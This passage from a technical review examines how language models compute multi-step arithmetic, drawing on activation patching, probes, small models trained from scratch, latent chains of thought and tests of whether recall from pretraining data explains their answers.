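At every position tested, the state held more than copies of the operands, but the test of whether it followed the operation gave no clear result. Patches with the copies removed had little effect, but this was also hard to interpret. When the model answered directly, removing the parts shared with the copies and the answer left only 35% to 54% of B's directions. In the small transformers, a patch that lost a similar share of directions sometimes failed to detect a value the model used.

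Shalev Merin therefore went back to replacing whole states, with pairs chosen so that a carried sub-answer would produce a distinctive result. Take these two problems:

- Target prompt: A=2+B, B=3+2, so B is 5 and A is 7.
- Source prompt: A=1+B, B=4+2, so B is 6 and A is also 7.

If the patched states carry B = 6 and the model then uses the target's 2, it should answer 8. Five tokens lie between B's equation and the position where the model predicts the answer: the semicolon, the question's variable and question mark, and the variable and equals sign that start the answer line. The experiment replaced the states of all five at every layer.

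In a second set of pairs, the first equation stayed the same but the value of B changed, so the two answers differed. With the source "A=2+B, B=4+2", the model should answer 8 if the five positions carry the new operand, the new B or the finished answer. There were 1,000 pairs of each kind, and the model had solved both problems in every pair. The first figure in each cell is for pairs that differ in B's first operand, and the second is for pairs that differ in its second.

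| States replaced, at every layer | Same answer: predicted result | Different answers: source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The five positions after B's equation | 0.3% / 0.2% | 8.1% / 8.3% |
| The token of the operand that differs | 90% / 88% | 99.8% / 99.9% |
| Only the equals sign | – | 5.8% / 5.4% |
| The other four positions | – | 1.1% / 2.0% |

The same-answer result is strong evidence that the model doesn't carry B by itself through these positions. A whole-state patch would have transferred B in any form, including one that a linear probe can't read. It would also have transferred separate copies of the operands, so the near-zero result rules those out. The model takes the operands from their own tokens. A probe can still read B at the last prompt token, but replacing the whole state there has almost no effect on the answer.

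The result of about 8% for different answers is harder to interpret. It is clearly above zero but below the 10% that Shalev Merin had set in advance as the threshold for concluding that the positions carry something. Most of the effect comes from the equals sign, and it appears only from about layer 20 of 28. The model may already hold a weak version of the answer there, or B, or copies of the operands in a form that works only with the same first equation. The breakdown by position was added later, with no decision rule fixed in advance.

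For direct answers, these results fit Kudo and colleagues' conclusion that the model doesn't work out the sub-answer in advance, at least not in a form that it carries past the sub-answer's equation. They don't show whether the model ever forms B as a separate step. With a chain of thought, the tests couldn't show whether the model already held B before it began to write. In the format that Kudo and colleagues used, replacing prompt states never changed the written B, but this check covered only 40 pairs. The re-test also covered only one of their nine models and one of their five difficulty levels.

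The operands' own tokens stop affecting the direct answer after layer 23, so the model seems to combine the numbers late. Shalev Merin notes that this timing would also fit a memorised table that gives the answer for each combination of the three numbers. Such a table wouldn't have to be large, because the same-answer experiment drew on at most 240 different problems, ignoring variable names.

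## Models trained from scratch on known problems

Outside researchers can't check whether Shalev Merin's problems were in Qwen2.5-7B's training data, so they can't easily rule out a memorised table of answers. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that even if a test problem never appeared online, the same problem with different numbers may have. They therefore generate all the training data themselves and train a model from scratch, so they know which problems are new to it. Because the task is small and well understood, it is also easier to notice when probes or patching give misleading results.

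### Carries in small addition models

In an early success, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a small transformer does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value like the hours on a clock (described in Quirke and Barez, 2023, *Understanding Addition In Transformers*). The model turned the addition into a rotation around a circle, much like the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark later looked for in large models.

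Modular addition of single tokens involves no carries. Quirke and Barez therefore trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on ordinary five-digit addition, with one token per digit. The training data included about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible problems, so nearly all random test problems were new. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it must account for a carry before it writes the digits that the carry comes from.

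When the researchers replaced the states at single positions with averages, only six positions mattered, starting with the equals sign. According to their account, the model works out one digit at each of these positions:

- One head adds the two digits in the current column and ignores any carry.
- Another looks one column to the right and registers whether the digits there produce a carry, add up to exactly 9, or do neither.
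- The remaining head looks two columns to the right and registers only whether there is a carry.

The MLP then has to turn one of 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations into a digit. Quirke and Barez believe that it has memorised all 60, but they did not test this.

This design can pass a carry through one column that adds up to 9, but not through two. In 45 + 55, the hundreds digit depends on the tens, which add up to 9, and on the carry from the units, and the heads can attend to both columns. In 445 + 555, the carry that decides the thousands digit comes from three columns away, which is too far for the heads. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the model would do badly on a rare type of problem, and experiments confirmed it. This is better evidence for their account than a good fit to problems the model solves, because many other methods would fit those too.

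Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 models, nearly all with two or more layers, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They altered 60% of the training problems to include more of the rare cases. In a test on a million questions per model, 29 of the models made fewer than ten mistakes, and such models can solve sums like 555,555,555 + 444,444,448. In the method the researchers propose, each column gets one of three values:

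$$ST_n = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the digits add up to 8 or less} \\ 1 & \text{if they add up to 10 or more} \\ U & \text{if they add up to 9} \end{cases}$$

A column marked $U$ has a carry that is still uncertain, and it takes its value from the column to its right. For 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens both start as $U$, but the units add up to 13. All three columns therefore produce a carry, and the answer, 1,003, starts with a 1.

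Patching supported this account in the four models that Quirke and colleagues studied most closely. A digit changed when patching altered only the carry that determines it, and stayed the same when patching left that carry unchanged. The probe results fit less well on timing. In the proposed method, the model has computed the final value of every carry by the equals sign, but the probes found each value only when the model was about to output the digit that depends on it.

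A search that removes one component at a time can miss components that work as a group. In one of these models, trained on both six-digit addition and subtraction, Quirke and colleagues kept only the components their search had identified. The model retained 89% of its accuracy on addition, but only about half on subtractions with a positive answer and 37% on those with a negative one. The search had missed a group of attention heads that together deliver the borrow. Patching the whole group changed the digit every time, but patching any single head had almost no effect. Restoring about ten components brought subtraction back to at least 94%.

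### Word problems with unseen solutions

Ye and colleagues trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2, with about 100 million parameters, on artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in a classroom. All arithmetic was modulo 23, so 17 + 13 equals 7. To keep the test problems new, the researchers removed the numbers and names from each solution to get a template, and assigned every template to either the training set or the test set. Solutions with 15 operations have at least 7 billion templates. The model solved 99% of new problems of the kind it had trained on, and also solved problems that needed more operations than any in training.

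These models write out their solutions, so they don't show how a model computes a direct answer. The probes also looked for which quantities the solution would need and which quantities depended on which others, whereas Kudo and colleagues studied sub-answers. The model's states contained information about the needed quantities before it wrote anything, and about the dependencies even before it had read the question.

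The split rules out recall of whole solutions, but the model may still look up the result of each step. There are only 529 ordered pairs of numbers modulo 23, so it has almost certainly seen every addition many times. Success on new templates shows that it can combine these steps in new ways.

### Step-by-step computation in a fixed order

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a similar 12-layer GPT-2 to answer directly. The problems were chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23, such as "a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d", followed by a request for c. The training set had every possible one-step calculation and, for each length from two to five steps, 25,000 different calculations, each with two sets of variable names.

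The researchers removed test problems that began with a multi-step calculation that also appeared in the training set. Otherwise, the model could have recalled the result of the first two steps and calculated only the third. When every problem listed its equations in the order needed to solve them, the model solved all test problems with up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had never trained on either length.

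To trace the calculation, Lin and colleagues changed the first number in a problem and patched activations in blocks of two layers by two tokens. The effect was strongest at the end of each equation, and it moved to deeper layers from one equation to the next. We would expect this pattern if the model finishes one step before it starts the next.

They then adapted the same-result control that Stolfo and colleagues had used for final answers, and applied it to intermediate values:

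| First two equations | Value of d |
|---|---|
| Original: a=4+6, d=a+5 | 15 |
| Same result: a=4+1, d=a+10 | 15 |
| Different result: a=4+1, d=a+4 | 9 |

From the third step onward, the patching effect mostly disappeared when d stayed the same but remained strong when d changed. This is good evidence that the later steps use d itself and not separate copies of the numbers it was computed from.

Another test limited how far back each token could attend. Each step takes up six tokens, and with a window of six tokens the model could no longer solve the problems. Its accuracy recovered quickly once the window included the end of the previous step.

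However, the fixed order makes the task easier. The variable in each equation always stands for the result of the previous equation, so the model doesn't need to use the variable's name.

### A shortcut that fails on subtraction

Lin and colleagues then trained a model on the same kind of problems with the equations in varying order. It still solved all two-step problems, but only about 40% of five-step ones. Its accuracy depended much less on their order than on whether the equations involved subtracting a variable.

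One of their examples shows why. The problem starts with m = 16 - 5 and ends with b = z + 22. In between, z is either m - 11 or 11 - m. Because m is 11, z is 0 in both cases and b is 22. Now suppose that the model skips m and z and just adds up the numbers with the signs it sees:

| Method | With z = m - 11 | With z = 11 - m |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | m = 11, z = 0, b = 22 | m = 11, z = 0, b = 22 |
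| Chaining the numbers | 16 - 5 - 11 + 22 = 22 | 16 - 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, which is 21 modulo 23 |

The shortcut fails in the second case because subtracting m reverses the signs of the numbers inside it, so 11 - (16 - 5) becomes 11 - 16 + 5. To chain the numbers correctly, the model would have to count how many later equations subtract a variable and flip a number's sign if that count is odd.

Training rewards the shortcut fairly often. A quarter of the equations after the first subtract a variable, so about 32% of five-step problems ($0.75^4$) contain no such equation, and chaining solves all of them. Only 0.4% ($0.25^4$) subtract a variable in all four equations after the first.

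The table gives accuracy on five-step problems with the equations in order, grouped by the number of subtracted variables. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 layers, from scratch | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained | 100% | 98% | 99% | 97% | 5% |
| The same, 50,000 calculations per length | 100% | 99% | 97% | 89% | 25% |
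| The same, 500,000 five-step calculations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained | 100% | 98% | 79% | 62% | 40% |

The results for the model trained from scratch fit the shortcut well. The model trained on a fixed order was almost as accurate on problems with many subtracted variables as on those with none, so subtracting a variable isn't too hard in itself. A more direct test would check whether the wrong answers match the chained sum, such as 21 in the example.

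Number chaining explains the larger models less well. A model that only chained numbers would fail as soon as one variable was subtracted, but GPT-2 Medium handles three subtracted variables and fails at four, the rarest case in training. It may have learned the common patterns of signs without learning the general rule. Lin and colleagues argue that more data doesn't fix the underlying flaw, but it did raise accuracy on the rarest case from 5% to 47%. These models also started from pretrained weights, so the experimenters no longer knew everything in their training data.

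The patching evidence for the shortcut also comes from the pretrained GPT-2 Medium. On three-step problems without a subtracted variable, only the number tokens and the output position affected the answer. When an equation subtracted a variable, the token for that variable also affected it. The model may therefore chain numbers when this works and look up the variable otherwise.

Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern of errors in four large models from 2024. GPT-4o solved nearly all three-step problems with no subtracted variables, but only about 30% of those with two. It solved more than 30% even of nine-step problems when they had no subtracted variables. The researchers could observe only GPT-4o's answers, so these results don't establish that it uses the same shortcut. Newer models may also do better.

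The shortcut would also explain why Shalev Merin found no sub-answer carried forward in Qwen2.5-7B. For "A=2+B, B=3+2", a model can add 2, 3 and 2 without computing B. Those prompts listed the equations in reverse order and contained no subtraction, so they allowed this shortcut.

### Latent chains of thought

In a latent chain of thought, the model produces a series of vectors before it answers and feeds them back into itself in place of written tokens. This gives it more passes through its layers than answering directly, but produces no readable steps. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied CODI, a method that trains one network both to write out its steps and to answer after six latent vectors. An additional training objective makes the internal states just before the answer similar in the two modes.

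Their main model had three layers with two attention heads each. From inputs $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ it had to calculate

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

and give the last state. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the states are 3, 13 and 66, which is 16 modulo 50. Each training run used 2,500 examples per sequence length, about 2% of the 117,649 possible problems with three inputs. The analysis used about 5,000 test problems per length.

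With three inputs, the only intermediate value is $s_2$, and linear probes could read it almost perfectly at all six latent vectors. To find out where the model uses it, Liang and Pan swapped in states from a problem with a different $s_2$ but the same $x_3$. In another test, they blocked the answer position from attending to all but one of the latent vectors and surrounding markers, changing which one was left each time.

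| Location | Swap produces the other problem's answer | Accuracy with only this location available |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the vectors | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| First vector | 80.1% | 87% |
| Second vector | 71.5% | 97% |
| Fifth vector | 0.5% | 47% |
| Sixth vector | 0% | 28% |

The results of the two tests differ most at the marker. Swapping the marker's vector changes the answer because the model produces all the other vectors after it, but the answer position gets almost nothing directly from the marker. Swapping the fifth vector has almost no effect because the earlier vectors still supply the original value. However, the model can solve nearly half the problems with the fifth vector alone, so that vector holds usable information.

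The last input, $x_3$, takes a different route. When Liang and Pan changed $x_3$, restoring the latent vectors recovered none of the model's accuracy, while restoring the answer position after the second layer recovered all of it. The model seems to combine $s_2$ with $x_3$ only at the end.

With four inputs, both intermediate values were readable in most training runs. With five or more, usually only the last one or two were readable, even with 32 inputs. Giving the model up to 20 latent vectors didn't change this. A related test used a pretrained one-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned with the same method on word problems. The two intermediate values were in the third and fifth of six latent vectors, and swapping in different values there lowered accuracy.

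Liang and Pan attribute the loss of the early states to the arithmetic itself. Multiplying by a number that shares a factor with 50 merges different states. If the next input is 10, for example, the states 3 and 8 both lead to 31. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 merge states, so there is a 93% chance that at least one of the last three inputs does. Much of the earlier history then no longer affects the answer. With a prime modulus, no input merges any states, so the model has to keep track of everything.

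The table compares models trained on up to 32 inputs and gives their accuracy over all lengths. The modulus determines the share of merging inputs.

| Modulus | Inputs that merge states | Written steps | Latent vectors | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 0% | 100% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 43 (prime) | 0% | 28.7% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 46 | 51% | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| 48 | 66% | 100% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
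| 50 | 59% | 100% | 44.0% | 25.8% |

Latent vectors helped most where the inputs merge many states. The low figure for 46 fits this explanation, because all but one of its merging inputs merge states only in pairs. But the model with written steps also did badly on 43, which suggests that some differences come from how well training happened to go. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a task without modular arithmetic, where they controlled the share of state-merging operations.

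The readable states also depended on training the network to write out its steps. Without that part of the training, the last intermediate value could no longer be read reliably from the final latent vectors. Removing only the objective that makes the two modes similar had little effect.

### From small models to large ones

Small models trained on the same task can look very different inside. Liang and Pan also trained ordinary transformers to answer the polynomial problems directly. In a three-layer model, the logit lens showed each intermediate state at the position of the next input, as if the model updated a running result while reading, but in a five-layer model it showed almost none of these states. The deeper model may have used another method or stored the states in a form the lens can't decode.

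Large language models differ greatly from these small ones in size and training. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their findings transfer to large models, and they cite the circuits that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku as a different way to add. Training only on addition, with long carries made artificially common, favors an exact procedure. Such carries are rare in ordinary text, so a model trained to predict it may do well enough by estimating the sum's size and working out its last digit. Carries also seem to work differently in Qwen3-4B. Wen and colleagues describe a continuous estimate that the model sometimes rounds the wrong way, whereas the small models sort each column into three clear cases.

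The effect of training data on the method a model learns may carry over to large models better than the circuits do. Using the same architecture, Lin and colleagues got step-by-step computation when the training equations came in one order and something close to chaining when the orders were mixed. Ordinary text also presents facts in many orders, which is a reason to expect shortcuts in large models. Running their same-result control on an open model could test this directly, using problems that subtract a variable and so can't be solved by simple chaining.

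## Recall from pre-training data as an alternative explanation

When a large language model completes "(17 + 25) - 9 =" with 33, its training data may have contained this exact problem, perhaps from a school worksheet. The data may also have contained only 17 + 25 = 42, or neither. Outside researchers usually can't tell which, unlike those who train small models from scratch.

### What different kinds of recall predict

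A model that recalls the whole problem retrieves 33 from the three numbers and two signs together, much as it retrieves Paris for "the capital of France". A model that recalls only the first step retrieves 42 for 17 + 25 and then subtracts 9. A model that recalls nothing computes both steps. The table shows what we would expect in each case. The patching test uses a state from another problem to replace the intermediate value 42 with 58.

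| Test | Whole problem recalled | One step recalled | Nothing recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes at each layer | 33 becomes readable, and the model has no need for 42 | 42 becomes readable before 33 | 42 becomes readable before 33, if the model starts with the brackets |
| Patch from 42 to 58 | The answer stays at 33 | The answer becomes 49 | The answer becomes 49 |
| Accuracy on rare numbers | Very low if the problem was not in the training data | Low if the step was not in the training data | About the same as on common numbers of similar difficulty |

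Probes and patches can't show whether a model calculated 42 as the answer to 17 + 25 or recalled it from pre-training data. Shalev Merin's test of whether the model follows the operation has the same limit, because a model could have stored separate answers to 17 + 25 and 17 - 25.

A successful patch of the intermediate value counts against recall of the whole problem, since a model that looks up 33 directly would not use 42. Patching an operand is less informative. If we replace the 17 with 31, the model should answer 47 whether it calculates the result or looks up the new problem in a memorised table.

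What counts as recall also depends on how much is recalled at each step. Someone who adds 17 and 25 on paper recalls that 7 + 5 is 12, and we would still say they calculated the sum. A model that has stored the 100 sums of two single digits and can combine them with carries is doing much the same. The heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found fall between an algorithm and memorised answers, because they implement memorised rules that can apply to problems that were not in the training data.

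### How many problems there are

Small numbers make it easy to generate prompts with single-token answers, but they also leave few distinct problems.

| Kind of problem | Calculation | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Two single digits, added | 10² | 100 |
| Three single digits with two plus or minus signs | 10³ × 2² | at most 4,000 |
| Two positive numbers with a sum of at most 300 | 299 × 300 / 2 | 44,850 |
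| Two three-digit numbers, added | 900² | 810,000 |
| Three three-digit numbers with fixed signs | 900³ | 729 million |
| Three ten-digit numbers, added | (9 × 10⁹)³ | about 7 × 10²⁹ |

Stolfo and colleagues' limits, with operands and results between 1 and 300, allow 44,850 different additions. Each takes about six tokens to write if every number is a single token and the sum ends with a line break, so the full list would take about 270,000 tokens. GPT-J and the Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a public text collection. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the Pythia models, reports that the Pile has about 207 billion tokens after near-duplicates are removed. A collection of that size could easily contain every one of these sums many times.

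The Pile is much less likely to contain a random problem with three three-digit numbers than one with fewer or smaller numbers. At eight tokens each, all 729 million problems with one pattern of signs would fill 5.8 billion tokens, or almost 3% of the Pile, and only a program that generates exercises would produce text like that.

The number of distinct steps grows more slowly than the number of problems. To solve every problem of the form $(a + b) - c$ with three-digit numbers by recalling each step, a model would need to store 810,000 sums. These sums range from 200 to 1,998, so it would also need to store 1,799 × 900, or about 1.6 million, subtractions. Together, these 2.4 million or so results would cover all 729 million problems. A large problem space makes recall of whole problems implausible, but it is much weaker evidence against recall of single steps.

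### Held-out problems and correct answers

Most probing studies train the probe on some problems and test it on others. This split shows whether the probe has memorised its training examples, but the model may still have seen the test problems during pre-training. Suppose a model has memorised every sum up to 300. A probe trained on 80% of these problems can learn how the model encodes the recalled answers, and then read the answers to the other 20%, which the model has also memorised.

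Many patching studies also keep only the problems that the model solves. Nikankin and colleagues did this when they looked for circuits, and Shalev Merin did it when choosing pairs of equation problems. There is a good reason for it, since it is hard to trace the source of an answer that the model doesn't give. But if models do better on familiar problems, the selection will favour those problems. Let $f$ be the share of familiar problems in the original set, $p$ the model's accuracy on them and $A$ its accuracy overall. Then

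$$\text{familiar share after selection} = \frac{f\,p}{A} \le \frac{f}{A}$$

GPT-J solved 23% of Nikankin and colleagues' additions. If 20% of the problems were familiar from pre-training and the model solved 90% of those, familiar problems would make up 78% (0.18/0.23) of the solved problems selected for analysis. Llama 3 8B solved 97% of the additions, so a familiar share of 20% could rise to at most 21%. Selecting only solved problems is therefore mainly a concern for weak models and difficult tasks.

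The values of $f$ and $p$ here are invented, and the effect is an inference. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether the problems in a patching dataset are more familiar to the model than the ones the researchers discarded.

### Number frequency and accuracy

The classic evidence for recall in arithmetic comes from older models. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied GPT-J and two smaller models trained on the Pile. They asked questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second number from 1 to 50, and counted how often the numbers appeared in the Pile. For pairs of numbers, they counted how often the two appeared within five words of each other. They then calculated a performance gap:

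$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{most frequent } 10\%) - \text{Acc}(\text{least frequent } 10\%)$$

The table gives GPT-J's results with 2 and 16 solved examples in the prompt. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Task and number of examples | Accuracy | Gap by first operand | Gap by both operands | Gap by first operand and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition, 16 | 88.6% | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
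| Multiplication, 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication, 16 | 40.9% | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |

The gaps for multiplication are enormous, and they are largest when the count includes the answer, as we would expect if the model recalled products it had seen. But numbers that appear often also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. This explains less of the difference between 23 and 24, which are neighbours but differed by more than 20 points in accuracy. (24 does have more convenient factors.)

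The counts also don't measure how often a particular equation appeared in the training data, because "23" and "18" can appear within five words of each other in a date or a football score. Even the rare numbers in this experiment occur millions of times in the Pile, so the results don't show what happens with numbers that are almost absent from the training data.

The same data indicate how strongly selecting for correct answers could favour common numbers. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J's multiplication accuracy was 77.6 points higher for the most frequent first operands than for the least frequent ones. Its accuracy on the least frequent group was therefore at most 22.4%, and it must have solved problems in the most frequent group more than four times as often. A dataset of its correct multiplications would be skewed by the same ratio. For addition, the ratio could be as low as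 1.2. This skew doesn't show that the model remembered the problems.

*Pythia* repeated the experiment with models of different sizes at several points in their training. For each saved copy of a model, it counted how often each number appeared in the text the model had seen so far. Models with fewer than a billion parameters did badly however common the numbers were. Frequency mattered more in larger models, and in multiplication the performance gap between the most and least frequent operands widened during training. All the models had the same type of architecture and saw the same data in the same order, which rules out some alternative explanations, but frequency is still linked to difficulty. The widening gap could mean that the models were memorising more products, or that they were learning to calculate with the most frequent numbers first.

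Token frequency can also affect tasks that don't rely on recall. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Pythia models could complete a pattern when it reappeared in a random sequence of tokens. Such sequences are very unlikely to be in the training data. The models could still complete the patterns, but they did worse when the patterns contained rarer tokens. A model may therefore handle rare inputs less well even when it is applying a general method. The frequency gaps in these tasks tended to level off during training, while the gap in multiplication widened, so poorer handling of rare tokens may not explain the whole effect in arithmetic.

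Later work with open training data has compared the wording of problems with the training text more closely. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, took pairs of related phrases from the questions and answers in several benchmarks. They estimated how strongly the Pile links a phrase $s^x$ from the question with a phrase $s^y$ from the answer as

$$P(s^y \mid s^x) = \frac{C(s^x, s^y)}{C(s^x)}$$

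where $C$ counts how often one phrase appears in the Pile, or how often the two appear in the same document. They then measured how closely the rank order of these values matched that of the Pythia models' own probabilities. The match was strongest for trivia questions. The researchers conclude that recall matters more for knowledge questions and generalisation more for reasoning.

The researchers' evidence on arithmetic is thin. The Pythia models solved less than 5% of GSM8K, so to compare performance with phrase counts, the researchers had to score how closely the models' written steps resembled the reference solutions. Written steps can resemble a good solution without containing any correct calculations.

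### Removing weights tied to memorisation

Another approach is to remove the parts of a model that it uses for recitation and see whether it can still do arithmetic. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues did this with OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). Loss is the model's prediction error, and curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a certain direction. A memorised passage is sensitive to small changes in some weights, but each passage depends on different ones. Averaged over a lot of text, the loss therefore looks flat in these directions, while it remains curved in the directions used by mechanisms that many inputs share.

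The procedure for one weight matrix $W$ is as follows:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens and record the vectors that enter $W$ and the gradients at its output.
2. Find the main directions $v_j$ of the input vectors and $u_i$ of the gradients, with strengths $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$.
3. Rewrite the matrix as $W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}$, where $C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$.
4. Rank the terms by their estimated curvature, $\lambda_i \mu_j$.
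5. Keep the terms with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

Merullo and colleagues edited two of the matrices in the MLPs of layers 23 to 25 and compared the model's performance before and after.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
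| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The mathematics tasks included plain addition and subtraction of two-digit numbers. On one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The damage was also specific to mathematics. On a harder multiple-choice benchmark, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% on mathematics but stayed at about 26% on computer science.

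Arithmetic therefore relies more than logical reasoning does on weights that few other inputs use. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the problems, or that precise calculation may need specialised directions in the weights. Kantamneni and Tegmark's rotation method could be an example of the second explanation. The edit would damage arithmetic in either case, so its effect is consistent with both explanations.

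Arithmetic might suffer for other reasons. The layers were chosen because editing them suppressed recitation, but they also lie in the later part of the network, where patching studies of other models locate much of the computation of the result. A slight error also makes a calculation wrong, whereas a small disturbance may not change which of four multiple-choice options the model selects.

The edit hardly affected common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but reduced performance on the chief executives of companies by 78%. If the model stores sums as it stores facts, the edit should reduce performance most on rare sums. A model that calculates sums, but less reliably with rare numbers, might show the same pattern, so a further test would need to compare common and rare sums whose numbers are equally common.

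### Contaminated benchmarks and redefined operators

Researchers also use published word problems, which may have been in the model's training data. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) checked this for GSM8K and for MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. They put other examples from the same benchmark before a problem and measured how well the model then predicted the problem's text. Related examples should normally improve the prediction, so the test counts a problem as memorised if they make its text less likely.

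| Model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 14.9% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.2% | 34.9% |
| Falcon3 3B | 70.8% | 78.1% |

Pythia 1.4B serves as a reference because its training data is older than both benchmarks. Its score of 14.9% on MATH shows that the test can flag problems for reasons other than exposure, or that some of the competition problems were online before the benchmark was compiled. The much higher scores of the newer models are still good evidence of exposure, especially on GSM8K. They don't justify the researchers' stronger claim that models can solve much of the MATH test set by recall, because the wording of a problem may be familiar to a model that can't produce its answer.

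Senatorov and colleagues created a version of GSM8K that gives the four operators new meanings, so that recalled answers are useless. Each problem has its own definitions, which combine the two operands. For example, $a + b$ might mean $2a + b$, and $a - b$ might mean $a - 2b$. Then (17 + 25) - 9 becomes 59 - 18 = 41, and a model that recalls the usual answer, 33, is wrong.

All five models had a contamination score of zero on this version. When the researchers trained four of them to give only the answer, none solved a noticeable share of the problems. With training on written steps, accuracy was between 8% and 37%. These results could mean that the models had relied on recall, but Senatorov and colleagues don't report a matching score for the original GSM8K. The new problems are also harder, since the model has to read the definitions and do several ordinary calculations for each operator.

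Another dataset in the same study supports this more cautious reading. Contamination was close to zero on iGSM, a set of word problems generated by a program, yet models trained to give only the answer solved 39% to 49% of the problems. The models could therefore answer at least some kinds of new problems directly, and the difficulty of the redefined operators probably explains much of the models' failure with them.

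Redefining operators also does not prevent the model from recalling single steps. To get 59, it may recall that 2 × 17 is 34 and that 34 + 25 is 59.

### Direct answers in frontier models

Today's largest models can answer harder questions without written steps, which makes recall both more important and harder to rule out. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors at Redwood Research and elsewhere tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They used 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge and other subjects, and did not let the models write any reasoning before answering.

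For each question, they measured or estimated the time $t$ that a person would need with a calculator, pen and paper. They then fitted each model's success rate with a logistic curve, which we can write as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha - \beta \log t)}}$$

The time horizon is the value of $t$ at which this probability is 50%. For GPT-5.5, it was about three minutes. Time horizons had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval from 167 to 691 days. When difficulty was measured by how many tokens of written reasoning OpenAI's o3-mini needed, GPT-5.5 reached 50% on questions that took about 1,500 tokens.

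Ward and colleagues accept that memorisation affects these figures, because some of the benchmarks test factual recall, but argue that many of the questions require a lot of reasoning, so the overall result is a good but imperfect measure of it. This is reasonable for a broad trend, and the doubling times for separate subjects were similar, between 246 and 387 days. The argument is weaker for any single question. A model may need only a single lookup to answer a problem that takes a person three minutes to calculate, and the problem would still count as three minutes in the model's time horizon.

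The researchers also keep their datasets private. This protects future tests from contamination but can't undo any exposure the models already had to public benchmarks.

Redwood's earlier finding that filler tokens improve direct answers in commercial models is weak evidence against recall of whole problems. A model that could retrieve the answer in one step should gain little from a row of dots after the question. But the extra positions could also help it retrieve separate steps, as they seemed to help DeepSeek V3 retrieve two separate facts.

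### Experiments that make recall less likely

The simplest way to guard against recall is to use large numbers. Wen and colleagues used sums of three ten-digit numbers, and there are far too many of these for Qwen3-4B to have memorised them. Its errors were also most common where the carry was close to a rounding boundary, which recalling whole problems wouldn't explain. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) likewise analysed the internals of Gemma 2 2B as it added numbers of up to nine digits.

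A model could still recall the sum of each column when the numbers are large. Larger numbers also take up more tokens, and accuracy usually falls. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) lists tokenisation and frequency in the training text as separate influences on numerical answers, so either could be responsible if a model does worse on seven-digit numbers than on two-digit ones.

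A model may also have seen large numbers in training. In *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025) trained models on nearly 1.3 million generated arithmetic problems with operands of up to seven digits. They sampled the operands so that longer numbers wouldn't dominate. A dataset like this contains only a tiny fraction of possible seven-digit sums, but it gives a model plenty of practice with the individual steps.

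Rare numbers of ordinary length avoid the change in tokenisation, but a wrong answer still has many possible explanations. As the random patterns showed, a model may do worse with rare tokens even when it can't be recalling anything. A correct answer is more useful, because it is evidence against recall if the training data is very unlikely to contain the problem.

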